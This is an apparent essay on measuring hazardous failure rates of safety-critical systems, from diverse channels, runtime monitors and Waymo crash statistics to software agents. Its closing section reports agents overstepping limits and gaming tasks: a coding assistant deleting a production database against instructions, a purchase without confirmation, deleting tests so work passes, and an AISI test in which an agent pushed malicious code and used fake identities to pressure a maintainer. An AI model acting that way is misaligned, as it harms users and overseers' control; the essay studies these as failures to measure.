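The agents' programs failed together 7 to 71 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Changing the programming language barely changed the number of shared failures. The shared specification may have caused some of these failures, but the blog's author knows of no published study of this.

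Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why channels developed separately do not fail independently. Some demands are harder than others, so if channel A fails, the demand is probably a hard one and channel B is more likely to fail too. Knight and Leveson's students, for example, gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were difficult.

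Suppose one demand in 1,000 is hard, and each of two channels fails on 10% of the hard demands and never on the others. Each channel's overall failure probability is then 10⁻⁴. Even if the channels fail independently on each hard demand, both fail on 1% of the hard demands, so the system's failure probability is 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the channels' overall probabilities would give 10⁻⁸, which is 1,000 times too low, even though the channels share no particular fault.

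The second channel still makes the system ten times better in this example. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, point out that voting among three programs had a considerable average benefit even in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Airbus has used diverse flight control software for decades, and Littlewood and Rushby knew of no critical failure where it was used. This evidence supports using diversity, but an engineer cannot infer from it how much a particular second channel will help.

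### Why testing cannot confirm independence at very low rates

Butler and Finelli show how much a redundant system's calculated failure probability depends on assuming that its programs fail independently. Suppose three programs vote once a second and each gives a wrong answer with probability 10⁻⁶ in each vote. If they fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

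Even a long test can miss joint failures. In another of their examples, each program fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and two fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A 100-year test would have a 92% chance of producing no joint failure. The testers might then assume the programs fail independently and calculate a system failure rate of 3×10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is more than 300 times as high.

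Engineers also cannot avoid the problem by measuring separately how often B fails when A does. To show with 95% confidence that B fails on at most 1% of A's failures, they need about 300 independent failures of A, and B must work in all of them. If A fails once in 10,000 demands, collecting 300 failures takes about three million demands. A failure-free test of the complete system would need about the same number to support the same claim of 10⁻⁶ per demand.

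A simulator can produce A's failures faster, but the simulated failures must resemble the ones that occur in service. If most simulated failures involve glare and most real ones involve fog, B's success in the simulator is weak evidence of how well it will work on the road.

Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence between versions for fairly unreliable software but can never confirm it at the lowest failure rates. This conclusion would hold even if a more realistic experiment than the multiversion ones, whose realism some researchers have questioned, had found no more joint failures than independence predicts. Being unable to confirm independence is less of an obstacle at 10⁻⁶ per demand, where testing the whole system may be feasible.

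### Shared errors in separately trained networks

The coding agents wrote conventional programs, so their results do not show how often two perception networks miss the same pedestrian. That rate depends on the networks and the conditions, so developers have to measure it for each pair.

Shared errors are simple to measure. Suppose two networks process recordings of 100,000 pedestrians and each misses 100. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian only 0.1 times on average, 1,000 times fewer misses than one network alone. If they both miss the same 20 pedestrians, the second network catches only 80% of the first one's misses, so the reduction is fivefold.

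The two networks are likely to fail on many of the same inputs. The National Academies volume attributes errors in vision systems to gaps in the training data, wrong labels, inherently ambiguous images and a tendency to favour common cases. Networks trained on the same dataset share its gaps and wrong labels, even if their architectures differ. Collecting a second dataset would help with those, but both networks would still tend to do worse on rare cases, and neither could recognise a person hidden from the camera by fog.

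A different kind of sensor, such as radar, can detect objects in fog that a camera cannot see. But radar may miss other things, and both signals usually pass through shared software. The National Academies volume describes a typical self-driving car in which eight vision components feed into common modules that combine their outputs, so a mistake in those modules could defeat all eight.

In 2008, shared processing caused an accident on an Airbus A330 near Learmonth in Australia. The software used a poor algorithm to remove spikes from data on the wing's angle to the airflow, and Littlewood and Rushby note that it had no diverse backup. They take the accident as a warning that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

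Shared errors are also easy to overlook in tests. Knight and Leveson criticise two earlier experiments in which researchers assumed that both programs were right whenever they agreed. Reviewing only the images on which two networks disagree would likewise miss the errors they share.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a component while the system runs and hands control to a simpler function when it detects a problem. For example, a learned planner might choose a car's path while the monitor checks whether the car can stop before the nearest object on its radar. If it can't, the monitor applies the brakes. The monitor doesn't have to choose a path, so it can be much simpler than the planner.

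If the fallback always works, the rate of hazardous failures is

λ(system) = λ(component) × P(monitor misses, given that the component has failed)

If the planner fails dangerously at 10⁻⁴ per hour and the monitor misses 1% of those failures, the system's rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour. The monitor's miss rate has to be measured only on cases where the planner has failed. A monitor that classifies 99.99% of all situations correctly could still miss half of the planner's failures, because the planner is working safely in nearly all of those situations.

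Burton measures a monitor in the same way, by the proportion of potentially hazardous errors that it catches, and says that developers must justify this proportion for each type of error. Suppose 90% of a detector's dangerous errors are sudden jumps in a pedestrian's position, and a plausibility check catches 99.9% of them. The other 10% are pedestrians whom the detector never reports, and the monitor catches half of those. It then misses

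0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509

or about 5% of all dangerous errors. Nearly all of this comes from the less common type. Burton warns that for some missed objects there may be no effective check during operation, so developers would have to prevent those errors by improving the component.

### False alarms and unsafe fallbacks

The formula leaves out hazards that the monitor creates. Littlewood and Rushby point out that letting either of two channels trigger a safety action reduces the chance of missing a needed action, but may increase how often the action happens unnecessarily. Emergency braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision, and after a real failure it can come too late to help.

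Suppose the planner still fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour. Emergency braking creates a hazard 2% of the time after a real failure and 0.1% of the time after a false alarm. At its first setting, the monitor misses 1% of failures and raises one false alarm every 1,000 hours. A more sensitive setting misses only 0.1% of failures but raises one false alarm every 100 hours.

| Source of hazardous failures | Rate per hour, first setting | Rate per hour, more sensitive setting |
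|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses a failure | 1×10⁻⁶ | 0.1×10⁻⁶ |
| Braking creates a hazard after a real failure | 2×10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁻⁶ |
| Braking creates a hazard after a false alarm | 1×10⁻⁶ | 10×10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 4×10⁻⁶ | 12×10⁻⁶ |

The more sensitive monitor catches more failures but makes the car three times as dangerous. At either setting, the total is well above what the simple formula gives. The National Academies volume describes the same trade-off for detectors that recognise when a system has left its permitted operating conditions. These detectors should catch essentially all departures while keeping false alarms acceptable.

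Monitoring works best when the system has a safe state to enter. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs calculated the same results and the signals turned red if they differed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if the difference between them was large enough. That was acceptable because the crew had backup procedures for continuing the flight and landing safely, but a monitor that disconnected an aircraft's only means of control would itself be a hazard.

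### Safety nets for known errors

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty if they can find every error before the system enters service. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for two simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft.

ACAS X chooses its advice from large tables. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, but current flight computers have only hundreds of megabytes. Researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce the tables and then compared the networks' answers with every entry. Wherever a network was wrong, they stored the correct answer in a list of exceptions. The system checks this list first and uses the network only if the input is not on it.

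| Version | Inputs that the networks got right | Size of networks and stored corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal manoeuvres | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical manoeuvres | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

The networks were wrong on roughly 7,500 inputs for horizontal manoeuvres and 810,000 for vertical ones, but the combined system agrees with the original tables on every listed input. A worse network would only need a longer list. The researchers trained and tested on the same data, normally a serious mistake, but here the network only has to memorise a finite table.

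The guarantee covers only the listed inputs. An aircraft's real position usually falls between them, so the system rounds it to the nearest listed input, whereas the original tables interpolate. Christensen and colleagues leave guaranteeing the continuous range to future work. Their versions are also much simpler than the real system. The horizontal one, for example, assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, while the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. The full tables could be up to 10,000 times as large.

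A safety net also cannot correct bad advice in the original table or a wrong position from a sensor. It suits a network that compresses a known function. Nobody has a complete table of correct answers for a pedestrian detector, so its developers cannot list the exceptions.

### Pairing a complex channel with a possibly fault-free one

Littlewood and Rushby propose another way to avoid estimating how often two channels fail together. Channel A is complex and will eventually fail. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may have no faults and never fail dangerously. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect".

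Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B contains a fault. B can fail only if it has a fault, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B has a fault) = p_A × p_B

Multiplying is valid here because whether B has a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. If an assessor knows p_A, learning that B has a fault doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. Hard demands don't invalidate the bound either, because it already assumes that a faulty B fails every time A does.

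The idea came from the Sizewell B reactor, whose main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and a claimed failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. If an assessor gave the secondary system a 1% chance of containing a design fault, the probability of both systems failing through design faults would be at most 10⁻⁵ per demand. Some pacemakers similarly have a hardware-only safety core behind more complex firmware.

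Burns and Littlewood extend the argument to systems that run continuously, where the system's failure rate is at most A's rate multiplied by the probability that B is faulty. They apply this bound to programs that must finish each calculation by a deadline, and suggest that the probability of a timing fault in a simple, well-analysed channel could be below 10⁻³. If B meets that figure and A misses deadlines at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the system's rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

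The weak point is the probability that B is faulty, which Burns and Littlewood admit is largely a matter of judgment. They give an example of a proof that was wrong. In 1994, researchers claimed to have proved the correctness of a method for analysing message delays on the CAN bus, a communication network used in cars. Manufacturers relied on the method for at least 20 million cars before others found a flaw in 2007. The flaw turned out not to cause missed deadlines, but the proof had not ruled them out.

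The assessor's uncertainties about the two channels may also be connected. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers misunderstood the requirements. If they did, p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 0.1. If they didn't, p_A is 10⁻⁴ and p_B is 0.001. Multiplying the average of p_A by the average of p_B gives about 2×10⁻⁶, but the average of p_A × p_B is about 10⁻⁵, roughly five times as much. Littlewood and Rushby warn about this dependence and say that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can allow for it with one extra parameter.

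The argument does not work if channel B is a second neural network. A pedestrian detector, for example, almost certainly fails on some inputs, so p_B is practically 1 and the bound is no better than A's own failure probability. The second network may still be useful, but the developer has to measure how often both channels fail together. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but they limit the simple product to cases where B is simple enough that it might be perfect.

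A verified monitor can meet that condition if its task is simple. A program that keeps a delivery robot below walking speed needs only a speed sensor and a comparison, and engineers can state exactly what it must do. A program that brakes for pedestrians cannot meet the condition if a neural network supplies their positions, because the network is then part of channel B.

Even a fault-free monitor protects only against the failures it covers. Suppose a learned controller fails dangerously at 10⁻⁴ per hour, and a simple monitor with a 1% chance of being faulty covers 90% of those failures. The covered failures contribute at most 9×10⁻⁷ per hour, but the uncovered ones contribute 10⁻⁵. Verifying the monitor more thoroughly would barely change the total, so the designers would gain more by extending its coverage or improving the controller.

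## Checking the figure against experience in service

Any calculated rate depends on assumptions, such as how often a monitor misses a planner's failures. Experience in service can check the rate directly, because a large fleet builds up exposure in real traffic, and faster than any test programme. But the fleet's records can support a rate only if the operator decided beforehand what to record.

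### Keeping usable records

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise operators to define in advance what counts as a reportable event, and to log each event with the exposure, software version, severity and any corrective action. Crash counts by version are of little use without the miles each version drove.

The events and the exposure must come from the same operation. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents involving automated cars by 23.4 million miles and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles, close to the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. As it acknowledges, the miles are only from California, but the incidents include some from elsewhere and some near misses that no driver would report to the police.

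Crash records may not be comparable even when the law requires companies to report. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes of automated cars, including minor ones. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found several ways these reports can mislead. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, but its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "None" finds almost only Waymo's crashes. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other party did. Towing is a poor measure of severity for these fleets because operators collect any car that cannot resume driving, even if the damage is slight. About half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be injured.

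To estimate under-reporting, an operator needs a second, independent record. Suppose the cars' logs contain 40 crashes, police and insurance files contain 30, and 24 appear in both. The logs include 24 of the 30 crashes in the police and insurance files, or 80%, so the true total is about 40/0.8 = 50. If both sources tend to miss the same crashes, such as a car brushing a cyclist who rides on, the total is higher than 50.

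### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes the most extensive record. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts all its crashes in the NHTSA reports, regardless of fault. The human baseline comes from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

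| Severity of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% |

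The crash counts here are approximate because they are derived from Waymo's percentages and its rounded numbers of crashes avoided. The intervals were calculated from those counts with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses. All three intervals lie far below the human rate, so the mileage is enough to show a difference at these severities, even though the serious-injury rate, based on three crashes, is uncertain by a factor of about 14.

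The comparison also holds after allowing for some doubts about the data. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. When Waymo cannot obtain the police report, it marks as "unknown" whether the crash belongs in the most severe class. Even ten more crashes in that class would bring the total only to 13, against 58 expected.

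Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. At the human rate there, about 1.9 such crashes would be expected over that distance, so human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none. A count of zero is much stronger evidence in Los Angeles, where about ten would be expected.

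It remains unresolved whether Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than the human rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, which would mean three or four fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo's most severe class combines deaths with serious injuries, so it could include between zero and three fatal crashes. The 95% upper confidence bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles if there were none, which is about the same as the human rate, and 1.7 if there were one. The human rate is also a national figure that includes rural roads and freeways, so a fair comparison would need a death rate for the streets that Waymo uses.

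Showing that the rate of fatal crashes is below 1.1 per 100 million miles takes about 430 million miles of driving if the test allows one fatal crash. Waymo's cars drove 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace they would reach the required distance in spring 2027. The result would still apply to a mixture of software versions.

### Who produced the evidence, and what it leaves out

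Waymo reported these results itself, although its researchers have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and other researchers can download the crash lists. Jang reports that an independent check by Teoh and colleagues (2026) for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that driverless Waymo cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. Police-reportable crashes include minor ones, so this figure does not contradict the larger reductions Waymo reports for injuries.

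Insurance claims are another source of evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo did this research with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it is not fully independent either.

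All these results apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Analysts object that the cars stay on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also says that its cities get no significant snow and that the baseline does not account for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

A crash rate also differs from a rate of hazardous failures. Many of the crashes probably involve no failure by the car. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Crash records also omit hazardous failures that hurt nobody, such as a car pulling out in front of a cyclist who swerves in time. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car as well. A record of hazardous failures would have to come from the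 cars' own sensor data, reviewed against a definition fixed beforehand.

### Updating the bound and setting a threshold for withdrawal

After k events in an exposure T, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is

U = mₖ/T

where mₖ is 3.0 for no events, 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two, 7.8 for three and 9.2 for four. These are the same multipliers as for a planned test. The bound falls steadily between events and jumps at each one. Successive editions of Waymo's results for serious-injury crashes illustrate this. (The count for December is an estimate from the 92% reduction that Waymo reported at 170 million miles.)

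| Data through | Miles | Crashes with serious injury or death | Upper bound per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | About 3 | 0.045 |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | About 3 | 0.035 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | About 3 | 0.029 |

If a fourth crash had happened in the last quarter, the bound would still have fallen slightly, to 0.034. A fourth and a fifth would have raised it to 0.039. Recalculating the bound every quarter and announcing success the first time it drops below the target reduces the confidence below 95%, as does extending a planned test after a failure.

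Withdrawal needs a separate rule, because a lack of proof that a fleet is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous. Every new fleet starts with a very high upper bound on its hazardous failure rate, so a rule based on that bound alone would withdraw it on the first day.

Suppose a regulator tolerates 0.05 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about a quarter of the human rate, and reviews the fleet after every 50 million miles. A fleet exactly at the limit would average 2.5 such crashes between reviews.

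| True rate | Chance of withdrawal at 7 or more crashes | Chance of withdrawal at 5 or more crashes |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 1.4% | 11% |
| Twice the limit | 24% | 56% |
| Four times the limit | 87% | 97% |

With the threshold of seven, the regulator would usually miss a doubling of the rate. With the threshold of five, it would detect a doubling more often but would withdraw an acceptable fleet at about one review in nine. The regulator can get an earlier warning from less severe crashes. At Waymo's current rate, 50 million miles produce about 34 injury crashes, and a doubling to 67 would be obvious.

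The number of failures should not be the only ground for withdrawing a system. If an investigation shows that a car hit someone because its software does not recognise wheelchairs, every car with that software has the same flaw, and the operator should restrict the fleet after the first crash. The statistical threshold is for failures that have no clear cause.

Zhao and colleagues consider a company that blames a fatal crash on bad luck and asks to keep its cars driving until their record again supports the original claim. They use their conservative method to calculate how many more miles without a death this would take. For a car with a very long clean record before the crash, the distance approaches 1/ε, where ε is the developer's safety goal in deaths per mile. If the goal is a hundred times stricter than the human death rate, the distance is about 9 billion miles, or 45 years at Waymo's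 recent pace. A regulator who accepts the company's argument should therefore not expect mileage alone to restore the claim.

### Disengagements and near misses

Crashes are rare, so developers would like to use more common events, such as disengagements, which California requires companies to report for their test cars. Zhao and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat the disengagement rate as a measure of safety. A company can lower the rate by telling its drivers to intervene less. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and pay less attention, so they miss some occasions when they should take over.

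An apparent fall in the disengagement rate may not be a real improvement. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's apparent fall of about 2% a month was indistinguishable from zero once they allowed for the variation in its monthly counts, which was about twice what a constant-rate model predicts. Cruise and Pony AI still showed a real improvement. Disengagement counts also exclude any dangerous behaviour that did not make the driver take over.

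Near misses do not depend on a safety driver, but they have a similar weakness. The crash rate is

λ(crash) = λ(near miss) × P(crash, given a near miss)

Suppose one version of the software has 100 near misses per million miles and one in 1,000 becomes a crash, giving 0.1 crashes per million miles. An update halves the near misses, but the remaining ones are more severe and one in 250 becomes a crash. Someone tracking only near misses would conclude that the car is twice as safe, although its crash rate has doubled to 0.2 per million miles.

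To use near misses as a substitute for crashes, a developer would need to measure the proportion that become crashes and show that it is stable across versions, cities and weather. A good test would be to predict the crash rates of several fleets from their near misses and compare the predictions with the actual rates. For disengagements, the developer could simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened, provided the simulation is realistic. Near misses and disengagements are useful for finding faults even without an established link to crashes.

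### Railway equipment at the highest integrity level

Railways have used electronic signalling for decades. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short (2019) tried to establish whether SIL 4 signalling equipment fails dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. The published data covered onboard units for European train control and four types of interlocking, the equipment that prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. Together they had run for about 710 million hours, with no known accident caused by an unsafe failure.

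Short calculated the rate as if one accident had occurred, which gives 1.4×10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 4.2×10⁻⁹. But SIL 4 limits the rate of unsafe failures, most of which cause no accident. Short had heard first-hand accounts of three unsafe failures, one of them during testing before the equipment entered service, and found almost no published records of others.

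He therefore used the ratio of incidents to accidents for another kind of event. Between 1992 and 2001, British trains passed red signals in potentially dangerous circumstances about 200 times a year, which led to four accidents, or one for every 500 such incidents. Assuming between 100 and 1,000 unsafe failures for every accident, he inferred a rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, at least ten times the SIL 4 limit. Adding guesses for equipment with no published data lowered the estimate to 10⁻⁸, which is the SIL 4 limit, and he reached no definitive conclusion.

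The ratio is the weakest part of the estimate. Because it is based on four accidents, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 200 to one in 1,800. It may also be different for false greens, because a driver who passes a red signal may already be braking, while one who sees a false green has no reason to slow down. If false greens cause accidents more often, the same accident rate implies fewer unsafe failures than Short inferred.

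The study had enough hours to test the claim. If the equipment had suffered no more than two unsafe failures in 710 million hours, the 95% upper bound would be 8.9×10⁻⁹ per hour, just inside the SIL 4 band. But the study lacked a complete record of the failures. Driverless fleets could have the same problem if they keep good records only of crashes.

### "Proven in use" claims

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) examines the argument, under IEC 61508, that software with a long record of safe operation needs no further evidence. In its example, a client wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. The calculation requires only 30 million hours at 95% confidence, or 46 million at 99%, but Ladkin and Littlewood say this approach generally won't work.

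Checking the figure against service experience requires proof that the chance of failure stayed constant, that every failure was detected, and that no unnoticed factor influenced the results. In one case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly, which showed that its earlier record had depended on a signal nobody had thought to log.

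Ladkin and Littlewood also require the inputs in the new use to have the same distribution as before, "Not merely similar; but identical". Their example is software with a maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its critical function. If the input that switches this mode on never appears in the old records but occasionally occurs in the new use, the software will fail in service despite its perfect record.

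Taken literally, this condition would rule out almost all field evidence, since no two years of traffic are identical. A simple inequality shows how strict it needs to be. Suppose a fraction δ of the demands in the new use are of kinds that never arose before, and the rest arrive in their old proportions. Then

P(failure in the new use) ≤ P(failure in the old use) + δ

For a target of one failure in ten million demands, δ must be below one in ten million unless other evidence covers the new demands, so the old and new operating conditions must be nearly identical. For a target of one in 100, a δ of one in 1,000 would matter little. A taxi fleet moving to a city with snow would exceed both limits.

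### Evidence across software versions

The learned component in a driverless car changes much more often than a railway interlocking. Pan and colleagues treat each update as a repair, which the developer has to test and then compare with the previous version in service. If each release counts as a new system, its exposure starts at zero, and the evidence for its failure rate depends on how long it stays in service. The following numbers assume Waymo's mileage in the second quarter of 2026 and its overall human baseline.

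| Time in service | Miles | Injury crashes expected at the human rate | Serious-injury crashes expected | Fatal crashes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.9 million | 15 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Three months | 50.7 million | 191 | 11 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

If a version performs like its predecessors, a week of service is enough to show that it has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Three months without a serious-injury crash would be strong evidence that its rate of those crashes is also lower than the human rate. A version in service for only three months could not show from its own record that its fatal crash rate is as low as that of human drivers.

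To count miles driven by an earlier version, the developer has to state why the new version is similar enough. It should say which parts have changed, whether the cars will drive in the same conditions, and how often the two versions behave differently. The inequality above also applies here, with δ as the proportion of trips on which they differ. Suppose the old version fails dangerously on one trip in a million, and replaying recorded trips shows different behaviour on one in 1,000. Without further evidence, the new version could fail dangerously on as many as one trip in 1,000.

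The developer can reduce this by reviewing the differences. If reviewers examine 3,000 trips on which the versions differ and find nothing dangerous, they can be 95% confident that no more than one in 1,000 differences is hazardous. The new version's rate is then at most about two per million trips. Finding 3,000 differences would take about three million recorded trips, but reviewers could ignore the trips on which the versions agree. The argument works best for small changes because of the limits of replay.

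New hardware makes it harder to argue that earlier service experience is similar enough to count. Waymo is adapting its sixth-generation system to a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, and began with a specialist on board. If the cameras are in different positions, the same street produces different inputs, which a replay of old recordings would not reproduce.

### Exposing people to collect the evidence

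Service evidence comes only after the system has put people at risk. Pedestrians and cyclists near a driverless taxi, unlike its passengers, have not chosen to take that risk. A failure-free test at 95% confidence lasts about three times the claimed mean, and a system that only just meets its limit would be expected to have about three hazardous failures in that time. It therefore seems hard to defend using the public to find out whether a system is safe.

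The usual defence of deploying the cars before the evidence was complete is that people were already at risk from human drivers. On Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about 55 more serious crashes over the same distance, so waiting would also have led to injuries. This argument is convincing for Waymo now, but it relies on knowledge that nobody had at the start. A developer whose cars turned out to be worse than human drivers could have made the same argument before its first trip.

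The objection therefore applies only to using service experience as the first evidence of safety. Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective validation and says it assesses readiness beforehand through a separate safety case. Deploying the cars in stages, as in confidence bootstrapping, also limits the harm. If the car might cause one serious crash per million miles, about five times the human rate, the expected number of serious crashes in a first stage of 100,000 miles is 0.1, compared with 0.02 for human drivers over the same distance. The regulator can then decide whether that extra risk is acceptable, and people on those streets can be told about it before the cars arrive.

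## Measuring hazardous failures of language models and software agents

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A software agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, which it can use for hours to carry out a task. Both can fail dangerously, but their failures are harder to define and count than those of a camera system that labels images.

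### Variable outputs and lasting actions

Unlike a frozen image classifier, a language model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so a question that gets a harmless answer today may get a dangerous one tomorrow. In the formula for failure probability, the indicator 1(x), which was either 0 or 1, becomes q(x), the probability that input x leads to a hazardous output:

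P(failure) = Σ q(x)·Pr(x)

One safe answer is therefore weak evidence that an input is safe. If q(x) is 0.01, the input passes a single test 99% of the time, but if 1,000 users send it, about ten will get a dangerous answer. Developers can turn off the random choice of tokens, but outputs still vary a little because of rounding errors and changes in server load, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

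Agents' tasks are also open-ended. An agent can make a program pass its tests in many acceptable ways and some unacceptable ones, such as deleting the tests. As with the delivery robot, it is easier to define a hazardous failure directly by its effects, such as a payment without the user's confirmation or a change to files outside a stated folder. Pan and colleagues would also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound. That seems too broad for a count of hazards, though developers may want to record such cases separately. Pan and colleagues count stopping to ask for help as a success, which fits the earlier rule that a car should slow down when its camera's output is uncertain.

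An agent's actions also affect what it does later. If it overwrites the only copy of a customer list in its first five minutes, it may work with wrong data for the rest of the day. Pan and colleagues point out that stored permissions and credentials can carry such effects into later sessions. The input x therefore has to include everything that has happened in the run so far.

Software agents' failures vary more in severity than those of most machines. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The same agents could also fail by putting a date in the wrong format. Developers therefore have to grade the severity of individual actions, because a single grade for the whole agent would give them very little information.

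### Responses, actions, runs, tasks and hours

The response is a suitable unit of exposure for a chatbot whose answers stand alone, but the choice is harder for an agent. Suppose a company gives a coding agent 500 tasks. The agent attempts each task twice, for a total of 1,000 runs, and each run lasts two hours and includes 200 actions. Reviewers find 20 hazardous actions, all in five runs, each on a different task.

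| Unit | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 200,000 | 1 action in 10,000 is hazardous |
| Run | 1,000 | 1 run in 200 includes a hazardous action |
| Task | 500 | 1 task in 100 includes a hazardous action |
| Hour | 2,000 | 1 hazardous action every 100 hours, or 1 affected run every 400 hours |

The rate per action is easy to improve without making anyone safer. It halves if a new version of the agent splits each command into two smaller ones. The rate per hour has the opposite problem, because running the agent twice as fast on better chips would double it even if every task remained as dangerous as before. The rate per run doesn't account for retries, and an agent that attempts a task twice has two opportunities to do harm.

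The task is probably the best unit for most agents, because it is what the customer wants done and it allows a comparison with a person doing the same work. The developer should publish the typical length of a task, since a week-long project offers more opportunities for harm than a ten-minute one. Hours suit an agent that runs continuously, such as one that maintains a server.

Under the earlier rule for clustered errors, the 20 hazardous actions should count as five hazardous failures if the actions in each run were part of one plan. The mean time between hazardous failures would then be 400 hours instead of 100.

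### The UK AI Security Institute's runs in July 2026

Public reports of agents doing something dangerous rarely include the number of runs that went well. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is an exception. AISI tested seven models as agents on hacking challenges in simulated computer networks. In 122 runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, or 0.16 per run. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs, or 8% (95% interval roughly 4% to 15%).

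In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces from AISI's technical report covers 34.5 hours. The attempt counts as a hazardous failure even though the maintainer refused the code and AISI has found no resulting harm.

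The overall figure of 8% conceals large differences between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs (95% interval) | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (10% to 36%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.1% to 15%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8%) | 0 |

If AISI had given each model the same number of runs and the shares had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 3.4%.

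All these intervals assume that the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI also says the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the intervals show, and a count of separate plans would be lower than 19.

The results do not give a rate for ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it says the models are not commercially available in this form. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt wrongly implied that the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make agents more likely to use forbidden methods, although some agents used them even when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody knows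 how often a customer's agent faces these conditions, so the results cannot be reweighted to match ordinary use. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

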